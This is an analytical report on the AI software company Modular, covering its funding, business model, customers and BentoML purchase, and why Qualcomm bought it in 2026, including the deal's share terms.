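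He did not discuss kernels, and part of his argument supports the other side. He wrote that rewriting and translating software was becoming a job for AI, and moving a kernel from CUDA to HIP is that kind of job. He also expected companies to benefit less from owning a large codebase. That would weaken Nvidia's hold on developers, but it would also make Modular's hundreds of thousands of lines of kernel code easier to reproduce.

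Other projects lend some support to his point about structure. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an agent moved the atmospheric model NICAM from Fortran to Kokkos, a C++ library for writing code that runs on several makers' chips. The researchers built programs for both Nvidia and AMD chips from that one version. The Nvidia program's kernels ran 1.38 times as fast as the original's on the same chip. Adjusted for the difference in hardware, the AMD program reached about 70 per cent of the Nvidia program's speed, possibly because it kept tile sizes chosen for Nvidia. With the agent, the portable version took less work to produce, and the researchers had only one codebase to check and maintain. The AMD program still needed tuning, though an agent could do that too.

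Agents also seem to benefit from a choice of languages. In *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026), the system used Triton where kernels had to be specialised quickly and kept easy to maintain, and CUDA C++ where speed depended on direct control of the hardware. Mojo's designers wanted one language to do both jobs. To test Mojo's value directly, researchers could give the same agents the same budget to write a set of kernels for Nvidia and AMD GPUs, once in Mojo and once in CUDA and HIP, and then compare the speed, the errors and the work needed for later changes.

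Mojo would start such a test at a disadvantage, because AI models have been trained on far more CUDA code than Mojo code. Modular has tried to compensate with instructions that developers can give their coding agents. Its *mojo-gpu-fundamentals* lists the Mojo equivalents of common CUDA commands for the agent to follow "over pretrained knowledge". By April 2026 the company was also promoting agents as users of its platform, with a post about how they had built a video-generation pipeline on MAX.

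## Funding, valuations and business model, 2022 to early 2026

Modular raised $380 million in three rounds before Qualcomm bought it. Investors funded its first three years, when it had little to sell.

| Announced | Amount | Lead investor | Valuation | Product at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | $30 million | GV | Not announced | None released |
| 24 August 2023 | $100 million | General Catalyst | About $600 million, according to press reports | CPU engine in early access, Mojo on a trial website |
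| 24 September 2025 | $250 million | US Innovative Technology | $1.6 billion, according to Modular | Mojo and MAX, free to download, for Nvidia and AMD GPUs |

### Money ahead of the product, 2022 and 2023

GV, the venture capital arm of Google's parent company Alphabet, led the first round. Greylock, The Factory and SV Angel also invested, according to SiliconANGLE's *Modular raises $30M to ease AI development and deployment* (2022). Modular had 25 employees at the time and expected to launch its platform within a few months, but the launch took ten months.

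Modular had no product to judge, so GV invested largely because of the founders. In GV's *Modular and Qualcomm*, the investor behind the deal recalls sending Lattner a cold email in 2018 and leaving their first meeting with a note to find a way to work with him "in any capacity". GV also argued in 2022 that modular designs had always displaced monolithic ones, as when minicomputers replaced mainframes, PCs replaced minicomputers and phones overtook PCs. Phones are a poor example, because the iPhone is one of the least modular computers on the market, with a main chip, operating system and programming language all designed by Apple.

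By the second round, Modular had announced Mojo and its inference engine. Modular's *We’ve raised $100M to fix AI infrastructure for the world's developers* (2023) called the engine the fastest of its kind, promised GPU support that autumn and reported more than 120,000 developers in the company's community. SiliconANGLE's *Modular nabs $100M for its AI programming language and inference engine* (2023) describes the 120,000 as developers who had expressed interest. It also notes that the engine was open only to early-access customers and that Mojo was not yet out, so few of the developers could have been using the products seriously. Modular released GPU support to the public in December 2024, more than a year late.

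That delay mattered because the shortage of GPUs was part of Modular's pitch. General Catalyst's *Our Investment in Modular* (2023) argues that existing hardware ran far below its potential because its software was a patchwork of incompatible parts. Jaiveer Singh Shekhawat (2023) of Reuters described Modular's software as a way to bypass expensive Nvidia chips. An engine that ran only on CPUs could do this for small models, but not for the large language models that were causing the shortage.

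Deep Nishar, who led the investment for General Catalyst, gave a reason that suited the product better. He said in TechTarget's *The compute problem AI startup Modular is targeting* that developers should not have to write separate code for each type of hardware, at a time when many companies trained models on GPUs and ran them on CPUs. In the same article, Mark Beccue, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, doubted that start-ups like Modular could get enough attention from large companies to explain their products. He said the same of OctoML, a rival that had raised a similar amount to solve the same problem.

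Modular did not disclose its valuation in 2023. The $600 million figure comes from The Information, which reported earlier that August that investors were discussing a round at roughly that value, citing two people with knowledge of the talks. Reuters credited the number to The Information, so it is not a separate source. Modular provided better support for the figure two years later, when it said its new valuation of $1.6 billion was almost triple the last one. If "almost triple" means between 2.6 and 2.9 times, the earlier valuation was between about $550 million and $615 million.

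### The $1.6 billion round, September 2025

Thomas Tull's US Innovative Technology fund led the third round. DFJ Growth joined, and all existing investors took part again, according to Modular (2025). Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, lists the $1.6 billion as a post-money valuation, which includes the new $250 million. On that basis, the new money bought about 16 per cent of the company, and investors valued the existing company at $1.35 billion. If the $600 million of 2023 was also a post-money figure, an early investor's stake grew to about 2.25 times its 2023 value in two years, somewhat less than "almost triple".

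This time investors had a working product to examine. Modular now called its software a "hypervisor for AI". A hypervisor lets one physical computer act as several separate ones, and VMware built a large business on this technology. DFJ Growth likewise wrote that VMware had made computing more flexible and that Modular was doing something similar for AI.

The comparison with VMware makes Modular's task sound easier than it was. VMware's main products ran existing programs, unchanged, on processors that shared one instruction set. AI chips from different makers have different instruction sets, so Modular had to redo part of its work for each maker. Modular was more like a company that sells one compiler for many processors, and free compilers such as GCC and LLVM have left little room for such companies.

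Krystal Hu (2025) reported for Reuters that Modular planned to spend the money on engineers, sales and moving from inference into training. It had little to show in training so far. In an interview with Latent Space that year, Lattner described a hackathon where four people who had never used Mojo or programmed a GPU wrote enough code in a day to train a model on top of MAX. He partly credited AI coding tools. His example shows that outsiders could extend the software quickly, but it did not test whether the software could keep thousands of chips working together for weeks, as training a large model requires.

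### What was free and what cost money

Modular made Mojo and MAX, the software that competed most directly with CUDA, free to use on CPUs and Nvidia's GPUs. Lattner told Latent Space that CUDA was already free and Nvidia already dominant, and that he wanted the technology to spread. In return for free use, Modular asked companies to let it show their logos on its website.

Modular charged for managing clusters of machines and for enterprise support, at a rate per GPU that its sales team negotiated with each customer. Lattner wanted to sell to companies that ran their own models on GPUs they owned or rented. He said many of them had signed three-year commitments for chips without knowing how many they would need, and that Nvidia would make those chips obsolete in one year. He thought that sending each request to the right machine could make such a cluster up to five times as cost-effective,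 but he offered no measurements.

Lattner contrasted this with the many companies that sell endpoints, which are internet addresses where a customer's program sends requests to a model the seller runs. He said these companies handled AI for their customers, whereas Modular wanted to enable customers' own engineers to run it. A bank or hospital, for example, could then keep its data and customised models to itself. He admitted that the endpoint companies had grown their revenue much faster, because they had not needed to build a replacement for CUDA first.

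The most a customer would pay Modular for speed alone is the amount it would save on GPUs. Suppose a company rents 1,000 GPUs at $2 an hour, or about $17.5 million a year, and serves its models with vLLM, which is free. If MAX gets 25 per cent more work out of each GPU, the company needs only 800 and saves $3.5 million a year. If vLLM's developers then halve MAX's lead, the saving drops to about $1.9 million. If the company has already committed to all 1,000 GPUs for three years, it saves nothing until it has more work for them to do, so the long contracts that Lattner complained about also made MAX harder to sell.

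Portability could be worth more than speed, since a customer able to switch to AMD can bargain with Nvidia. But a company that uses only popular models can often make that switch with vLLM, which also runs on both makers' chips. Modular's software was worth the most to companies with unusual models or custom kernels, but those companies also had to rewrite the most code before they could use it.

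Hu reported that by September 2025 Modular had widened its plans to include charging businesses by usage and sharing revenue with cloud providers that offered its software. Sacra describes the revenue share as a percentage of what customers spend on the provider's platform. This arrangement would bring Modular customers without a large sales force, but the cloud provider would control the relationship with them.

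The closed compiler was also a commercial asset. Lattner told DFJ Growth that Modular was keeping tighter control of its core compiler technology "for both technical and business reasons". This was franker than his explanation to Latent Space, which was that the software was unfinished. Once Modular promised to publish the Mojo compiler in 2026, it gave up most of that advantage and depended more on what it could charge for management, support and hosting.

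### Named customers and no published revenue

When Modular announced its 2025 round, it described an "emerging alliance of co-architects". The businesses it listed included the AI company Inworld and the San Francisco Compute Company, and the research teams included the trading firm Jane Street. It also listed Oracle, AWS, Lambda and TensorWave as cloud providers, and AMD and Nvidia as hardware makers.

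The list does not separate companies that paid Modular from companies that worked with it in other ways. The San Francisco Compute Company ran its batch service on Mammoth, and TensorWave had supplied machines for the MI355X work. According to Modular, AWS carried MAX in its online marketplace, which made AWS a distributor but not necessarily a customer. Hu wrote that Modular served Nvidia, AMD, Oracle and Amazon, but did not specify what any of them bought.

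GV later wrote that Modular's users included hedge funds with high-frequency trading clusters, very large cloud companies that used several kinds of chip, and chipmakers that used the software while developing their own products. GV named none of these users, and it held shares in Modular and was celebrating the company's sale. The best-documented case of live use remains the healthcare company Hippocratic AI.

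Modular published no revenue figure, including in its 2023 and 2025 funding announcements. Sacra's profile of the company lists its funding and valuation but not its revenue. Outsiders therefore cannot compare the $1.6 billion valuation with sales or tell how many users paid.

In September 2025 Modular reported tens of thousands of downloads a month, growing by 75 per cent monthly, and more than 24,000 stars on GitHub, where programmers use stars to bookmark projects they like. Downloads growing at that rate for a year would rise more than 800-fold, so the growth must have been a short burst from a low base. The download count may also include repeated downloads of the same package by automated systems.

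The company also said that its software handled trillions of tokens a day; one trillion a day is almost 12 million a second. Eleven months later, the figure in Modular's *ModCon 2026* (2026) was "billions of tokens per minute". One billion a minute is 1.4 trillion a day, so both descriptions fit a volume of two or three trillion a day. Usage may have grown a great deal in between, but the figures are too imprecise to tell.

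### Partners with software of their own

Lattner called Modular's approach to the industry a "Switzerland" strategy, and told Hu that the aim was to create a level playing field, not to crush Nvidia. Modular needed good relations with every chipmaker to get early access to new chips, technical help and machines for testing. But each chipmaker already offered its own software, and their reasons for helping Modular differed.

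AMD had the most to gain from Modular. Many buyers avoided AMD's GPUs because of the software, so a faster alternative could help AMD sell chips even if Modular collected the fees. But AMD was also improving ROCm and contributing to vLLM, both of which were free. Its customers would have less need of Modular if that work succeeded, but if it failed, fewer companies would buy AMD's chips or want software for them. Modular's best opportunity was therefore when AMD's hardware was attractive but its software still lagged.

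Nvidia's interests were more mixed. Fast new software gave its customers more for their money, and Nvidia had been a partner since Modular's first GPU preview in 2023. But software that made it easy to leave Nvidia threatened the company's hold on developers. Nvidia responded by improving its free libraries and buying Modular's competitors. Sacra lists Nvidia's purchases of Run:ai, whose software shares GPUs among users, and OctoAI, formerly OctoML, which Beccue had mentioned alongside Modular in 2023. OctoAI was the start-up most comparable to Modular, and both had promised to loosen Nvidia's dominance.

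Cloud companies rent out chips, and many would have welcomed a way to find customers for AMD machines as easily as for Nvidia ones. The largest were harder to win over because Amazon and Google design AI chips and supply compilers for them. Sacra points out that they can bundle such software with everything else they sell. A customer already paying Amazon may see no reason to add another supplier.

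Sacra also warned that depending on one chipmaker might not yet be painful enough for customers to switch. In the AI boom, many companies cared more about getting enough GPUs and launching products quickly than about which supplier they used. They would also have to do the work of adopting new software before they benefited from portability, which helps when prices change or a better chip appears.

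Lattner responded to doubts about Modular with patience, comparing them to those he had heard about LLVM, when GCC's developers told him that a project with 20 years of work behind it could not lose to a newcomer. He said he would love to see PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang build on MAX, which would have turned Modular's main competitors into its distributors. However, Apple backed LLVM for years and the project never had to earn a return of its own, whereas Modular's investors had put in $380 million and expected a return.

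### BentoML and a cloud of Modular's own

On 10 February 2026 Modular bought BentoML, which makes open-source software for packaging AI models and running them in the cloud. Lattner, Yang and Davis (2026), in *BentoML Joins Modular*, wrote that more than 10,000 organisations used BentoML, including over 50 of the Fortune 500. They gave no price. BentoML called the deal a "strategic product acquisition" and said that the two companies had spent months working together on customers' systems.

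The products had little overlap. MAX made a model run fast on a particular chip, while BentoML handled the surrounding work, such as combining several models in one application and managing the cloud machines they ran on. BentoML could also run inside a customer's own cloud account, which suited companies that did not want their data to leave. The purchase gave Modular a way to reach many users, though most of the 10,000 organisations presumably used the software for free.

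BentoML also had a paid hosting service, BentoCloud. In a question-and-answer session a week later, Modular said it would keep BentoCloud running for existing customers and use it as the basis for a new service, Modular Cloud. Lattner described Modular Cloud as a vision and asked people to wait until later in the year for most of the results. When a forum member asked about Mammoth, Modular's own cluster manager, he replied that Modular would not drop it and that it already worked well within BentoML.

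In his conference slides of 18 May, Dakkak presented Modular Cloud as a "glass-box" cloud, in contrast to services whose workings customers cannot see, and divided it into endpoints, clusters and a lab. Modular's *Dedicated inference, Dedicated engineers* describes one offer, an endpoint reserved for a single customer and priced per minute, with a choice of Nvidia's B200 or AMD's MI355X. Modular advertised it as "Our compute, our infrastructure, our GPUs" and assigned its own engineers to each customer.

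Less than a year earlier, Lattner had told Latent Space that other companies were better at buying and reselling GPU capacity. The change made commercial sense because an endpoint brings in money from the first day, and the customer does not have to learn Mojo or install MAX. Hosting also let Modular profit directly from portability. If its software could run a model equally well on either maker's GPUs, it could use the cheaper ones and keep part of the difference, without persuading each customer that portability was worth a fee.

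It also meant that Modular had to pay for GPUs whether or not customers fully used them, and that it competed with endpoint sellers and cloud providers it wanted as partners. In 2022, its founders had called for a neutral company with no hardware or cloud of its own. Modular no longer fit that description, even before Qualcomm made an offer.

### Spring 2026

In March, hours after Huang's keynote at GTC, Nvidia's annual conference, Lattner gave a live interview to the journalist Alex Heath at the stand of Nebius, a cloud company. Heath introduced him as the person most determined to challenge Nvidia's dominance and titled the interview "We're in a tidal wave of new chips". More kinds of chips meant more demand for software that could run on all of them, but also more work for Modular's engineers.

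*Modular Opens Edinburgh & San Francisco Offices* (Bronsdon, 2026) announced the two new offices on 10 April. The Edinburgh office was in a university building for data science and AI, close to one of Europe's large computer science departments. Modular had about 150 employees by June, WIRED reported, up from just over 130 the previous September.

Modular was probably not short of money. If it had 150 employees costing $400,000 a year each, a plausible figure for senior compiler engineers, it would spend $60 million a year on staff. At that rate, the $250 million it raised in September 2025 would last about four years, before counting revenue or the cost of GPUs for its new cloud. Reuters' *Qualcomm to buy startup Modular for $4 billion in AI software push* (2026) reported that Qualcomm agreed to buy the company for nearly $4 billion on 24 June 2026, nine months after the round.

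## Why Qualcomm wanted an AI software company

### Falling sales of phone chips

Qualcomm gets most of its revenue from processors and modems for smartphones. It also collects royalties on its wireless patents, mostly from phone makers, so both of its main businesses depend on how many phones people buy. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, phones accounted for about 72 per cent of its chip sales.

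Those sales held up until the end of 2025. Converge Digest's *Qualcomm Completes Alphawave Semi Deal* reports that handset revenue grew by 3 per cent, to $7.8 billion, in the December quarter. In the quarter to 28 June 2026 it was $5.09 billion, 20 per cent less than a year earlier, according to Qualcomm's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US markets regulator. Revenue from chips for cars and for other connected devices (the "internet of things", or IoT) rose by $753 million in the same quarter, but handset revenue fell by $1.24 billion.

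Qualcomm gave two reasons for expecting more trouble. The first was that memory chips had become scarce and expensive, partly because of demand from AI data centres, so phone makers cut production and used up their stocks of Qualcomm's chips. The second was that Apple had begun to replace Qualcomm's modems with its own, a loss that will probably outlast the memory shortage. Qualcomm also relied heavily on two customers, which provided 44 per cent of its revenue over nine months.

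The data centre business was too small to make up for this. Qualcomm reported data centre revenue together with that of other small units, including one that works for governments. The group took in $165 million in the June quarter. Data centre revenue was $88 million higher than a year earlier, mostly because Qualcomm had bought the chip company Alphawave. Just before the Modular purchase, then, data centres brought in between $88 million and $165 million a quarter, at most 1.7 per cent of Qualcomm's revenue. The group lost $214 million before tax that quarter, compared with $10 million a year earlier.

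### The AI200, the AI250 and the software around them

In late 2025 Qualcomm announced the AI200 and AI250, two accelerators for inference in data centres, which it planned to sell as cards or in complete racks. According to Converge Digest's *Qualcomm Expands Data Center AI Portfolio*, both use Hexagon, the neural processing unit (NPU) Qualcomm developed for its phone chips, and LPDDR, a low-power memory common in phones. LPDDR is slower than the memory on Nvidia's data-centre GPUs but cheaper, so a card can hold a larger model for the same money.

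That matters for generating text, because the speed depends mainly on how fast a chip reads its memory. A card that reads 500 gigabytes a second, for example, can produce at most 31 tokens a second for a single user of the 16-gigabyte Llama 3.1 8B. The AI250 is meant to ease this limit with near-memory computing, which does some arithmetic beside the memory so that less data has to travel. Qualcomm advertised a tenfold gain in effective bandwidth, which would raise the limit in this example to about 310 tokens a second.

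Some analysts doubted that the design would be fast enough. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Q4 25 Earnings* called this concern fair but gave Qualcomm the benefit of the doubt until it published more technical details. The first large customer was Humain, a Saudi AI company, which planned to install 200 megawatts of the equipment in 2026.

A company moving a chatbot from vLLM on Nvidia's GPUs to an AI200 would need the software that any new accelerator requires: a compiler (in this case for Hexagon), fast kernels, a runtime and a serving system that works with the chip.

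For a popular model, Qualcomm could supply all of this and the customer would have little to change, but a company with its own CUDA kernels would have a much harder time. Such kernels are often hard to move even between Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. Hexagon is built around vector and matrix units instead of a GPU's thousands of threads, so programmers would have to restructure the kernels as well as translate them.

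Qualcomm had long offered tools that convert trained models to run on the Hexagon processors in phones, and its earlier data-centre card, the Cloud AI 100, came with a compiler. For the new chips it promised a "rich software stack" that would work with the leading AI frameworks, according to GamesBeat's *Qualcomm marches into the data center with AI chips*. This software would serve customers with standard models, but Qualcomm had no widely used language for writing custom kernels, and few outside programmers knew its data-centre chips. Its tools also did not let customers run the same code on the Nvidia GPUs that most of them would keep while moving to Qualcomm's chips.

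Modular could help with these gaps, but Qualcomm most needed software for Hexagon, and Modular's published results were only for CPUs and GPUs. Lattner had conceded in 2025 that the company still had to prove its design on custom chips. NAND Research's *Qualcomm Acquires Modular for its Hardware-Agnostic AI Software Layer* lists Qualcomm among the makers whose chips Modular supported, but doesn't specify whether this meant Hexagon or only CPUs. Unless Modular had done unpublished work on Hexagon, someone still had to write the back end and the demanding kernels for it.

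### Alphawave, Ventana and the reported talks with Tenstorrent

Modular was one of several companies that Qualcomm bought to build up its data centre business. In December 2025 Qualcomm completed the purchase of Alphawave for $2.3 billion, mostly in shares. Alphawave designs custom chips and high-speed wired connections that move data between chips and between machines. Qualcomm also bought Ventana, which designs CPUs based on RISC-V, an open alternative to the instruction set that Qualcomm licenses from Arm. The quarterly report mentions seven other purchases in the nine months to June 2026, for a total of $1.1 billion, but does not name the companies.

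Qualcomm was also said to be pursuing Tenstorrent, which designs AI accelerators and RISC-V processors. After the Modular announcement, NAND Research still called this "reported (and unconfirmed)". The quarterly report, which covers purchases up to late July, discloses no agreement with Tenstorrent.

These deals were largely a way to hire engineers. Qualcomm recorded almost all of Alphawave's price, $2.2 billion, as goodwill, the part of a price that a buyer cannot assign to specific assets, and attributed it mainly to Alphawave's workforce. In investor slides, Qualcomm counted more than 35 strategic acquisitions in five years and gave "technology capabilities and teams" as one of their aims.

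### The targets of June 2026

Qualcomm announced the Modular deal on 24 June 2026, the day it presented its plans to investors in New York. It nearly doubled its fiscal 2029 target for non-handset revenue, to $40 billion (Qualcomm, 2026). The table compares the new targets with those of November 2024 and with fiscal 2026, which ended three months after the event.

| Source of revenue | Fiscal 2026 | 2029 target, set in 2024 | 2029 target, set in 2026 |
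|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | $6.0 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| IoT | $7.1 billion | $14 billion | Over $14 billion |
| Data centres | About $0.3 billion (June forecast) | None | Over $15 billion |
| Total without handsets | About $13.4 billion | $22 billion | $40 billion |

About $15 billion of the $18 billion increase was to come from data centres, where Qualcomm barely had a business. Qualcomm also expected handsets to provide only a third of its chip revenue by fiscal 2029. If the other two thirds came to $40 billion, handsets would bring in about $20 billion, less than the $24.1 billion of fiscal 2026. Since Qualcomm expected sales of chips for Android phones to grow by about 5 per cent a year, it had presumably allowed for losing Apple as a customer.

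The slides also show when Qualcomm expected each data centre product to start bringing in significant revenue. Connectivity chips were due first, in fiscal 2026, followed by custom chips for individual customers in the last quarter of calendar 2026. AI accelerators were due in the second half of fiscal 2027, from about April 2027, and server CPUs a year later. The planned CPU has more than 250 cores, according to Qualcomm (2026).

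Qualcomm set a data centre target of $5 billion for fiscal 2027. It expected two hyperscalers (the largest cloud and internet companies) to spend more than $1 billion each on custom chips. It described accelerators and CPUs that year as investments ahead of revenue. A hyperscaler that orders a custom chip usually controls its software too, as Google does with its TPUs. Modular's software matters more for accelerators that Qualcomm sells to many different buyers, so it could contribute little to the 2027 target but much more to the 2029 one.

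### Which reasons required a purchase

In announcing the deal, Qualcomm (2026) gave several reasons for buying Modular. One was "optimal day-zero performance" on its new AI hardware, meaning that models should run fast on the day a chip goes on sale. This is the best argument for owning the company, because compiler engineers need a chip's design long before its release and can do more if they can ask for changes to it.

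Chipmakers share such plans with partners, and Modular had adapted its software to AMD's MI355X in two weeks without AMD owning any of the company. But that chip closely resembled earlier ones that Modular supported. A back end for Hexagon would take longer, and Modular had only about 150 employees, who were also working on Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs and a new hosting service. Qualcomm could have paid Modular to assign engineers to Hexagon, but it would have been harder to write a contract that kept Modular from changing its priorities or selling itself to a competitor, as OctoAI had sold itself to Nvidia.

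Qualcomm also wanted a "silicon-agnostic compute layer", software that runs on any maker's chips. It could have achieved this through a partnership. Mojo and MAX were free to download, Lattner had invited chipmakers to work with Modular, and the company had promised to publish the Mojo compiler's source code in 2026. Qualcomm could have paid for a Hexagon back end and licensed the parts that stayed closed. Owning Modular worked against this goal because it gave other chipmakers a reason to be wary of the software.

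Third, Qualcomm wanted closer relationships with developers, model creators, hyperscalers and enterprises. Buying Modular gave it Modular's contacts and reputation among programmers, but Qualcomm could not make any of these people and companies use its chips. Many had come to Modular because it did not favour one chipmaker. They could have tried Modular's software on a Qualcomm accelerator just as easily if Qualcomm had partnered with Modular instead of buying it.

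Qualcomm had a stronger reason to own Modular for its broadest ambition, a single platform from phones to data centres. When the deal closed in July, Qualcomm (2026) listed personal and industrial AI among the uses it had in mind. Modular's founders had wanted to support phones in 2022, but the company then concentrated on servers, and this was the aim for which it had the least to show. Reworking its software for phones, cars and factory machines would take years and mainly benefit Qualcomm, so an independent start-up would have had little reason to do it unless Qualcomm paid for all the work.

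Finally, Qualcomm wanted Modular's team, which it could not have gotten through a partnership. Some of Modular's executives, like Alphawave's, had to stay for four years to keep part of their shares.

Buying Modular gave Qualcomm an experienced compiler team sooner than it could have recruited one, which mattered because it needed its accelerators to sell from 2027. Qualcomm could instead have followed AMD and contributed to free software that developers already use, such as vLLM. That would have reached more programmers than Mojo had, but AMD had been doing this for years and its software still trailed Nvidia's.

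### Support and doubts among analysts

NAND Research thought the deal's logic was sound. It argued that attempts to challenge Nvidia with chips alone had repeatedly failed because software was the real constraint, and that Qualcomm had "identified the correct battleground". It added that AI companies were shifting their spending from training, where CUDA is strongest, to inference, where portable software helps most. The firm called the price steep but worth paying for a scarce asset, provided the integration worked and the software stayed credibly open. It discloses that it works with many technology companies, possibly including those it wrote about.

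An individual investor who blogs as yogesh002 was more sceptical. The main objection in *Qualcomm QCOM Deepdive* was that Qualcomm had never shipped data-centre chips at scale and that Modular's software was unproven. The blogger also counted Qualcomm's dependence on China, the source of 46 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2025, among its biggest risks.

Both views can be right, because an accelerator needs good software to sell, but good software does not make a slow chip fast. If an AI200 costs more per token than a GPU, customers will have no reason to buy it, however easily their code runs on it. Customers who can move from Nvidia to Qualcomm without rewriting their code can move back just as easily, so Modular's software would give Qualcomm a chance to compete but not the lock-in that CUDA gives Nvidia.

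### The Amazon agreement and the November results

On 8 September 2026 Qualcomm (2026) announced that it would develop several generations of custom chips with Amazon, along with optical connections for its data centres. The chips are for inference, according to Constellation Research's *Qualcomm lands AWS deal for custom chips, interconnects* (2026). StorageReview's *Qualcomm and Amazon Sign Multi-Generation Deal for Custom AI Inference Silicon* notes that the companies named no specific parts or delivery dates.

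Qualcomm gave Amazon a warrant, the right to buy 25 million Qualcomm shares at $161.26 each, which takes effect in stages through 2036. SiliconANGLE reports that some of the shares depend on Amazon buying up to $60 billion of Qualcomm's products. Amazon has not promised to make these purchases. The warrant works like a discount for a large customer. If Qualcomm's share price rose to $200, Amazon could make about $970 million on the full warrant, or 1.6 per cent of $60 billion.

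The agreement is good news for Qualcomm's data centre plans but offers little evidence about Modular. Qualcomm was working on custom chips before the purchase, and in April 2026 it reported that a project for an unnamed leading hyperscaler was on track (Qualcomm, 2026). Amazon writes compilers for its own AI chips, so it may not need Modular's.

Qualcomm's 4 November results showed how much it needed such customers. Handset revenue fell 26 per cent from a year earlier, to $5.14 billion, while automotive revenue rose 89 per cent to $1.99 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Qualcomm Handset Revenue Falls 26% in Fiscal Fourth Quarter* (2026). Qualcomm now expected Apple to rely primarily on its own modems.

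Qualcomm kept its target of $5 billion in data centre revenue for fiscal 2027, about 17 times the $0.3 billion it had forecast for fiscal 2026. It also expected revenue outside handsets to grow by more than 60 per cent, or about $8 billion, and data centres would have to supply more than half of that increase.

Qualcomm's chief executive, Cristiano Amon, told analysts that supply, not demand, was limiting the data centre business, and that another hyperscaler had ordered optical connectivity chips. *The chips are down* (Wheatley, 2026) reported both remarks and said the share price fell more than 6 per cent after hours. It put data centre revenue for the quarter at $650 million, which cannot be right, because phones, cars and IoT made up $9.0 billion of the $10.4 billion total and licensing usually brings in about $1.3 billion. That leaves little more than $100 million for everything else.

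To reach $5 billion, Qualcomm needs an average of $1.25 billion a quarter from data centres. It forecast total revenue of $10.4 billion to $11.2 billion for the first quarter of fiscal 2027. The midpoint of that range is only about $360 million above the previous quarter's revenue. Unless phone sales drop sharply again, most of the $5 billion will have to come later in the year.

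## The terms of the sale and the price paid, June and July 2026

### Five weeks from the first report to completion

On the evening of 22 June 2026, US time, Bloomberg reported that Qualcomm was in advanced talks to buy Modular for about $4 billion. Bloomberg Law's *Qualcomm Is Said to Near Deal for AI Software Firm Modular* (2026) attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter, who thought an announcement might come within weeks and warned that the details could still change. Qualcomm declined to comment.

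Qualcomm announced the agreement less than two days later, before the US stock market opened on 24 June, without giving a price. The main term, disclosed in a securities filing, was that Qualcomm would issue up to 19.2 million of its shares to Modular's owners, according to Manufacturing Dive. Reuters multiplied that number by the previous day's closing price and got $3.92 billion, the source of the "nearly $4 billion" in many headlines.

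Verdict reported that the deal needed regulatory approvals and that the companies expected to complete it in the second half of 2026. The deal closed on 28 July, 34 days after the agreement, and Qualcomm announced it the next day. US law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of a purchase this large and usually to wait 30 days, which the authorities can extend by demanding more information. The 34 days left almost no time for an extension, so the US review was probably routine. Users of rival chips already had vLLM, SGLang and the chipmakers' own libraries, which would have weakened any concern that Qualcomm might keep Modular's software from working well on those chips.

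Qualcomm's share price moved a great deal during these weeks. The prices in the table are estimates from published percentages and totals.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Qualcomm's shares |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June | Bloomberg reports the talks in the evening | About $222 at the close |
| 23 June | Technology shares fall | Down 8%, to about $204 |
| 24 June, morning | Qualcomm announces the agreement | Up 1.5% before the market opens, then down about 4% |
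| 24 June, evening | Investors react to Qualcomm's new targets | Up 12–15% after hours |
| 26 June | Technology shares fall again | Most of the gain gone |
| 28 July | Qualcomm completes the purchase | About $172 |

### The jump in Qualcomm's shares on 24 June

Investors knew about the agreement to buy Modular before the market opened, and by late morning they had pushed Qualcomm's shares down by about 4 per cent. The shares jumped only in the evening, after Qualcomm had presented its plans in New York. This timing suggests that the purchase contributed little to the rise, although *Qualcomm shares jump 14% on Modular acquisition, guidance upgrade* (Deutscher, 2026) named it first among the reasons. *Qualcomm forecasts $15 billion data center chip sales by 2029, shares soar* (Rooprai and Nellis) credited the rise to the sales forecast in its headline.

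Investors had other news to react to. Besides its new targets, Qualcomm presented a server CPU, the Dragonfly C1000, and an AI accelerator, the AI300. Barchart's *Why Qualcomm (QCOM) Stock Is Up Today* also mentions an agreement to supply Meta, the CPU's first major customer, with several generations of chips. Fortune (2026) reported that the chief executives of Meta and Microsoft endorsed Qualcomm in videos shown at the event.

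The size of the jump also makes the Modular purchase an unlikely cause. Qualcomm had 1,057 million shares at the end of June, worth about $210 billion at $200 each. A 14 per cent rise adds about $30 billion, more than seven times the price of Modular. For the purchase to explain the whole rise, investors would have had to believe that Qualcomm was paying a small fraction of what Modular was worth.

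The morning's 4 per cent drop took more than $8 billion off Qualcomm's value, over twice what it had agreed to pay for Modular, so investors cannot have been reacting only to the price. The larger drop on 23 June followed the Bloomberg report, but Invezz's *Qualcomm eyes Modular AI deal as stock falls on tech selloff pressure* (2026) attributes it to a sell-off across the technology sector. Investors were also weighing a report that Qualcomm might spend $8 billion to $10 billion on Tenstorrent. Because so much happened in three days, the share price can't be used to estimate what investors thought of the Modular deal.

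### A fixed maximum number of shares

In an all-stock deal, the buyer pays the seller's owners with its own shares instead of cash. The two sides can fix either the total value of the payment or the number of shares. If they fix the value, the buyer issues more shares when its share price falls and fewer when it rises. If they fix the number, the seller's owners know how many shares they will get but not what those shares will be worth when the deal closes.

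The agreement set a maximum of 19.2 million Qualcomm shares, so Qualcomm's existing shareholders knew they would give up no more than a little under 2 per cent of the company. Modular's owners took the risk of a fall in the share price and would have gained from a rise. At $230 a share, the maximum would have been worth $4.4 billion.

The difference mattered by the end of July. If Qualcomm had promised $3.92 billion worth of shares, it would have had to issue almost 23 million at the completion price of about $172. Instead it issued about 18 million, which gave Modular's former owners roughly 1.7 per cent of the enlarged company.

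Qualcomm could have paid in cash, but the $3.92 billion price would have taken nearly half of the $8.3 billion it held in cash and marketable securities on 28 June. In the nine months to June, it had also spent about $6.8 billion buying back 42 million of its own shares, at around $160 each. The shares it issued for Modular replaced less than half of the shares it had bought back, and each was worth more than the average price Qualcomm had paid.

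The timing favoured Qualcomm in another way. Its shares had risen by 72 per cent in three months, according to Invezz. Qualcomm's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to the US markets regulator, values the shares held by outside investors on 27 March at $134.0 billion, which works out at about $126 a share. At that price, 19.2 million shares would have been worth $2.4 billion. Unless Modular's owners had accepted a much lower price in March, Qualcomm would have needed over 30 million shares to offer them $3.92 billion.

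### From $3.92 billion to $3.1 billion

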